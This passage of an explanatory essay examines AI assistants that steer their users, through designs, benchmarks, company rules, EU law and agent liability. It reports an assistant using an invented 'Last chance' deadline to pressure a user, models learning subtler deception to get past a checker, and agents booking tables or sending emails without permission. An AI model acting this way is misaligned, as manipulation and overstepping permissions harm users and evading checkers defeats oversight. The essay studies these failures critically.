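Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) describes five "angels-on-the-shoulder", tools meant to help people make decisions they would endorse. The most relevant is a guardian angel that steps in uninvited. It monitors a user's mail, chats and documents for signs that the user is about to do something risky, unkind or contrary to their stated values. Depending on how serious the problem looks, it does nothing, shows a small visual cue, asks a question or gives a full warning. It offers buttons to rewrite a message, delay it or get a second opinion. A simple version would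 be an email plugin that catches angry messages and suggests a cooling-off period.

Such a plugin could help people like those who regretted the messages Claude drafted for them. Another sketch, a news feed, would ask people a few days later whether what they read was worthwhile. A reply assistant could collect ratings the same way, after the recipient answers. Sharma and colleagues suggest that assistants check in with users periodically, as people do in their relationships.

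Forethought expects users to put up with a guardian angel only if it is very reliable, and acknowledges that people may find it paternalistic. A guardian angel could also be misused, because it has to detect when somebody is tired, hurried or upset, which is also when they are easiest to pressure. Ruth's assistant could use the same signals to find the best moment for "Last chance". Forethought calls tools that constrain or manipulate people's choices "fallen angels", and a developer might turn a guardian angel into one just by changing the goal score.

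### A model of one person

In *Guardian Angels*, the writer Gwern Branwen (2026) uses the same name for a more ambitious design. He thinks ordinary chatbots serve the companies that own them and have the same bland personality for everyone. He proposes training a language model to share a single user's values and preferences, so that its goals conflict as little as possible with the user's.

The model would learn from the person's emails, chats and notes, and keep training as new text arrived. Comparing the judgments of several separately trained copies could give an estimate of the model's confidence in an action. When confidence was low, the system would send the person a question and train on the answer so that the question never had to be repeated. Branwen wants most of the questions to come early, with the number then falling to a few hard ones a day.

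This design is meant to keep sponsors from influencing the model. Branwen insists that nobody's aims but the user's should shape it, including its developer's ideas about good behaviour. He also speculates that it would be hard to hijack, because a model with a fixed identity would treat orders hidden in a stranger's email as mere reading material. He advises designers to aim for a system that costs more than $1,000 a month at mid-2026 prices, and has founded a startup to build it. In summer 2026 he was exploring a prototype based on about a gigabyte of his own writing, but he reports no results from it.

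An assistant that faithfully copied Ruth would become less firm when Colin goes quiet. Branwen would presumably reply that people have to develop themselves and give the model something worth copying, but Ruth wanted help with that. Weinberg found that an assistant trained on his messages pulled him back toward familiar habits.

Branwen also argues that drift in the model's values is acceptable if it is too slow and subtle to matter much within one lifetime. But users are unlikely to notice such drift. If Ruth's own values drift along with the model's, the two will still agree, so comparing them won't reveal the drift. And as the model asks fewer questions, she gets less practice at answering them.

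### A second assistant, and time without one

A second assistant from a different company could check Ruth's cues before she hears them. Unlike Ruth, it would have no stake in the raise. It would compare each cue with the facts in her mail and with a plainer way of saying the same thing.

This would protect Ruth from hearing a frightening cue, which she can't do for herself. But the checker would need to be accurate. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 cues put unfair pressure on her, and the checker catches 45 of them but also flags a tenth of the other 950. Then 95 of its 140 alarms would be false, and she would soon stop listening to it. The checker may also miss pressure that works only on her, unless it has as much information about her as the first assistant does. If both assistants run on similar models, they may miss the same things. And an assistant trained to get past the checker may learn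 subtler methods, as Williams's model did when the researchers filtered out its lies about bookings.

A provider could also plan periods without help, to protect users' skills and make it easier to stop using the assistant. The assistant might stay silent in easy conversations, offer a hint before suggesting wording, or turn off one day a week. The customer-support outages can't show whether such breaks help, because they were rare and unplanned. The results for people who asked for hints in Liu's second experiment give weak support to offering hints first.

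A fixed schedule would be unfair to Weinberg, who uses his assistant to speak faster, and it might leave Ruth without help on the day of her meeting. Users should therefore set their own schedules. Providers have little reason to encourage this if they earn more from people who use the assistant every day.

### The raise again

Suppose Ruth has an assistant like Koralus's on Wednesday evening and a second assistant checking her cues on Thursday.

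On Wednesday, the assistant asks her what she did this year that Colin would find hard to replace, and she thinks of the Leeds contract. It asks what would make her decide to wait, and she says she wouldn't push if somebody's job were at risk. It asks for the lowest figure she would be glad to accept, and she settles on $55,000. Finally, it asks what she would like to hear if she freezes, and she picks "Leeds contract".

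On Thursday Colin says that budgets are tight and stops talking. The assistant in her ear still ranks the cue "Last chance" first, but the cue goes to the checker before it reaches her. The table shows how the checker might treat that cue and others.

| Proposed cue | What the checker finds | What Ruth hears |
|---|---|---|
| "Last chance" | Nothing in her mail mentions a deadline | Nothing, but she can read the cue after the meeting |
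| "Last chance", when pay closes on Friday | The cue is true, but its wording is meant to alarm her | "Pay closes Friday" |
| "Leeds contract" | The cue is true, and she chose it herself | "Leeds contract" |
| "Mention Dana" | The cue is true, but its purpose is to make Colin feel guilty | Nothing, unless she has approved this tactic |

Choosing "Leeds contract" over "Last chance" still costs Ruth $500 a year in expected pay. The Wednesday conversation might make up some of this, because she now has her own reason for asking. It also helps with a problem the checker can't solve, which is telling whether Ruth wants to stop or is losing her nerve. If Colin says his job is at risk, she already knows she wants to stop.

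The checker can act this quickly only if it has examined the likely cues beforehand. It also needs information about what each cue is for, because a check for false statements alone would let "Mention Dana" through.

### Measuring support for the user

A buyer can't judge these designs from their descriptions, so independent tests of how assistants behave would help. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 language models for six behaviours they associate with human agency, which they define as a person's capacity to deliberately shape their future through action.

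A language model, GPT-4.1, wrote and filtered the test messages, leaving 500 for each behaviour. Another model, o3, started each response at ten points and deducted points for each fault on a list. The scores below are averages across all 25 models.

| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Makes a request without some crucial information | 24.2% |
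| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, ahead of money or another ordinary benefit | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Sends a dense paragraph containing one false statement | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision, and promises to act on the answer | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance on a problem without being told the answer | 33.5% |
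| Maintain social boundaries | Invites the model to become a partner, financial adviser or similar | 33.0% |

Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but did worst at avoiding value manipulation, scoring 25.1% compared with 56.2% for Meta's. Newer models weren't always better. The latest ones asked many more clarifying questions, scoring 62% to 81%, but Anthropic's scores for social boundaries fell from around 90% for Claude 3.5 models to between 12% and 24% for Claude 4 models.

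Ruth's assistant could do well on the value test, which gives models credit for accepting what users say they value and helping them act on it. "Last chance" serves Ruth's stated goal, and none of the six tests checks whether an assistant frightens people into doing what they asked for help with.

Each test is a single message. People also disagree about what supports agency. When 468 people judged a sample of the responses, o3's judgments were closer to their average (0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement) than individual people's judgments were to one another (0.32). Sturgeon and colleagues ask developers not to treat the scores as a target.

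In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) tested ten newer models in conversations of up to six turns. They drew 809 measures from 26 benchmarks, including HumanAgencyBench. A language model played each user and tried to make the assistant fail. Another model judged whether the assistant had shown a particular good or bad behaviour.

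Across 48,540 conversations, the assistants showed the good behaviours 68.7% of the time and avoided the bad ones 53.1% of the time. The figures were 56.0% and 43.9% on measures of agency and purpose, and 72.7% and 45.8% on measures adapted from HumanAgencyBench. We can't compare these figures with the 2025 scores to see whether models have improved, because the newer test gives yes-or-no verdicts on whole conversations with a user who keeps pushing.

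The ten models varied widely in how often they avoided bad behaviours. GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 68.4% of the relevant conversations and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 29.8%. The judge model, GPT-5.6 Luna, may have favoured its own family, since the two GPT-5.6 models came first. The judge agreed with the majority of human experts in 83.3% of the cases checked. All ten models failed every time on one group of tests, about interfering with users' plans, and the researchers want to audit the scoring before they blame the models.

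In one conversation, a simulated user asked Terra to help weigh a safe but dull job against a promising one in another city. Terra first asked about money, career growth and whether the move could be reversed. The user grew frustrated and demanded a definite answer, and Terra replied, "Turn down this offer." When the user challenged this, Terra admitted that it had sounded too certain. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues count this as a failure because Terra replaced the user's decision with its own. But the user had asked for an answer, and Forethought would let an assistant give one if it had enough information. A low score can therefore mean that an assistant took over the user's decision, or that it gave an answer the user requested when the researchers think it should have resisted.

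### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude comes closest to addressing Ruth's case. It tells Claude not to exploit people's psychological weaknesses or bypass their rational agency, and to appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. Claude should also suspect something has gone wrong if it wouldn't be comfortable telling people how it is influencing them. Companies that build products on Claude may not turn it against their users' interests, for example by having it create false urgency.

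The "Last chance" claim breaks these rules because there is no deadline. The disclosure test is more useful when everything the assistant says is true. For example, an assistant that delayed its cues until the silence had unsettled Ruth would have trouble telling her that it had done this.

But the test depends on the model's comfort, and a model that sincerely believes it is helping may be comfortable even when it is doing harm. The models that Williams and colleagues trained nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. A stricter test would be whether users would object if they knew what the model was doing.

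OpenAI's December 2025 Model Spec forbids a model to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, whether through psychological manipulation or by hiding relevant facts. This rule covers an assistant that pushes its maker's products, but it fits Ruth's assistant poorly because the agenda is hers. The document's honesty rules would prohibit the invented deadline, but they apply less clearly to a true cue chosen because it makes her panic.

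Such rules describe how a company wants its models to behave, but training may not make them behave that way. A company that builds an assistant on somebody else's model can also add its own system for choosing among the model's drafts. The model might then follow its rules in every draft while the added system picks whichever one scares Ruth most.

### Article 5 and its harm threshold

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" if three conditions are met. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or someone else.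 Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

If Ruth worked in the European Union, the "Last chance" cue might meet most of these conditions. It is deceptive, it makes her worse at judging whether to speak, and she might have stayed silent without it. The provider could dispute the last point, since she had already planned to ask. Its stronger defence is that she got a raise. The ban depends on outcome harm, and an assistant that manipulates people toward their own goals will often cause little or none. Being manipulated probably doesn't count as significant harm by itself.

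The result could be different if the assistant hid the email saying that Colin had to cut a job. If Ruth's demand then made her the obvious choice, she could suffer serious financial harm. The provider couldn't defend itself by showing that it never intended this, because the Act's introductory recitals say the ban doesn't require an intention to cause significant harm. The recitals also mention harm that accumulates over time, in connection with AI that exploits vulnerable people. That might help someone who could no longer manage without an assistant, though it would be hard to prove.

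Article 5 separately bans AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities, with the same harm threshold, but only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Ruth's fear of silence is not due to any of these. The article also bans using AI to infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. That ban might apply even to a guardian angel that listened for fear in Ruth's voice during the meeting to help her.

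EU consumer law has no such harm threshold. It bars businesses from using misleading or aggressive practices that push consumers into transactions they wouldn't otherwise have made. It would apply if the assistant frightened Ruth into renewing her subscription, but not if it pushed her to ask her employer for more money, because that isn't a consumer purchase.

### Loyalty, and acting in someone's name

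Another approach is to require providers to be loyal to their users. Aguirre and colleagues proposed this for AI assistants, and the idea has a longer history in privacy law. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, has argued that some online companies should count as "information fiduciaries", with duties to their users like those that doctors and lawyers owe to clients. The Data Care Act, a bill Senator Brian Schatz first introduced in 2018, would have imposed a duty of loyalty on online services, barring them from using people's data to benefit themselves at users' expense in ways that caused foreseeable and material harm. Congress has not enacted it.

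A duty of this kind would help with the assistant that recommended a sponsor's restaurant for a second date. It would do little about "Last chance", which gave the provider no advantage over Ruth. A broader duty to act in users' best interests could cover that case, but somebody would have to decide what Ruth's best interests are. If the provider decided, the duty might give it an excuse to overrule her.

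The law on human agents has a more useful rule, which is that people who act for somebody else generally have to pass on facts they know the person would want. A similar duty would stop an assistant from hiding the email about Colin's mood, without anyone having to decide whether Ruth should ask for the raise.

The rules are more developed for assistants that act in a person's name. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a binding contract even if no human reviews it. Under a law like this, the seller of the Toronto keyboard would have had a hard time getting out of the deal just by arguing that Muse, not he, had agreed to the price. He would have done better to argue that he had never given Muse permission to accept low offers.

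In *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?*, Vogel (2026) reports that California now prevents companies from escaping civil liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. Vogel, who runs the AI governance organisation EqualAI, also describes a proposal from Senators Hawley and Murphy. Under it, the federal law against computer hacking would also apply to those who build or run an AI agent that recklessly does damage.

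These rules determine who can be sued, but the user still has to notice the problem. One investor asked the assistant Instinct to look for open dinner reservations. It booked a table instead, and he ended up with a $200 cancellation fee, which he could at least see. A public record kept by the security firm Manifold lists 59 incidents with AI agents since July 2025, and the median incident took 70 days to become known.

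Vogel wants permissions to be specific, so that letting an assistant read an inbox never lets it send email. She also wants companies to decide before launch who will investigate mistakes and compensate users. Finally, she wants independent testers to confirm that an assistant disconnects when a user revokes its access. This test would have caught the inbox summary that Instinct sent to Claire Vo.

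All of this assumes that the assistant acted without permission. Ruth gave her assistant permission to help, and it never contacted Colin. She asked him for the raise herself, so legally the request is hers.
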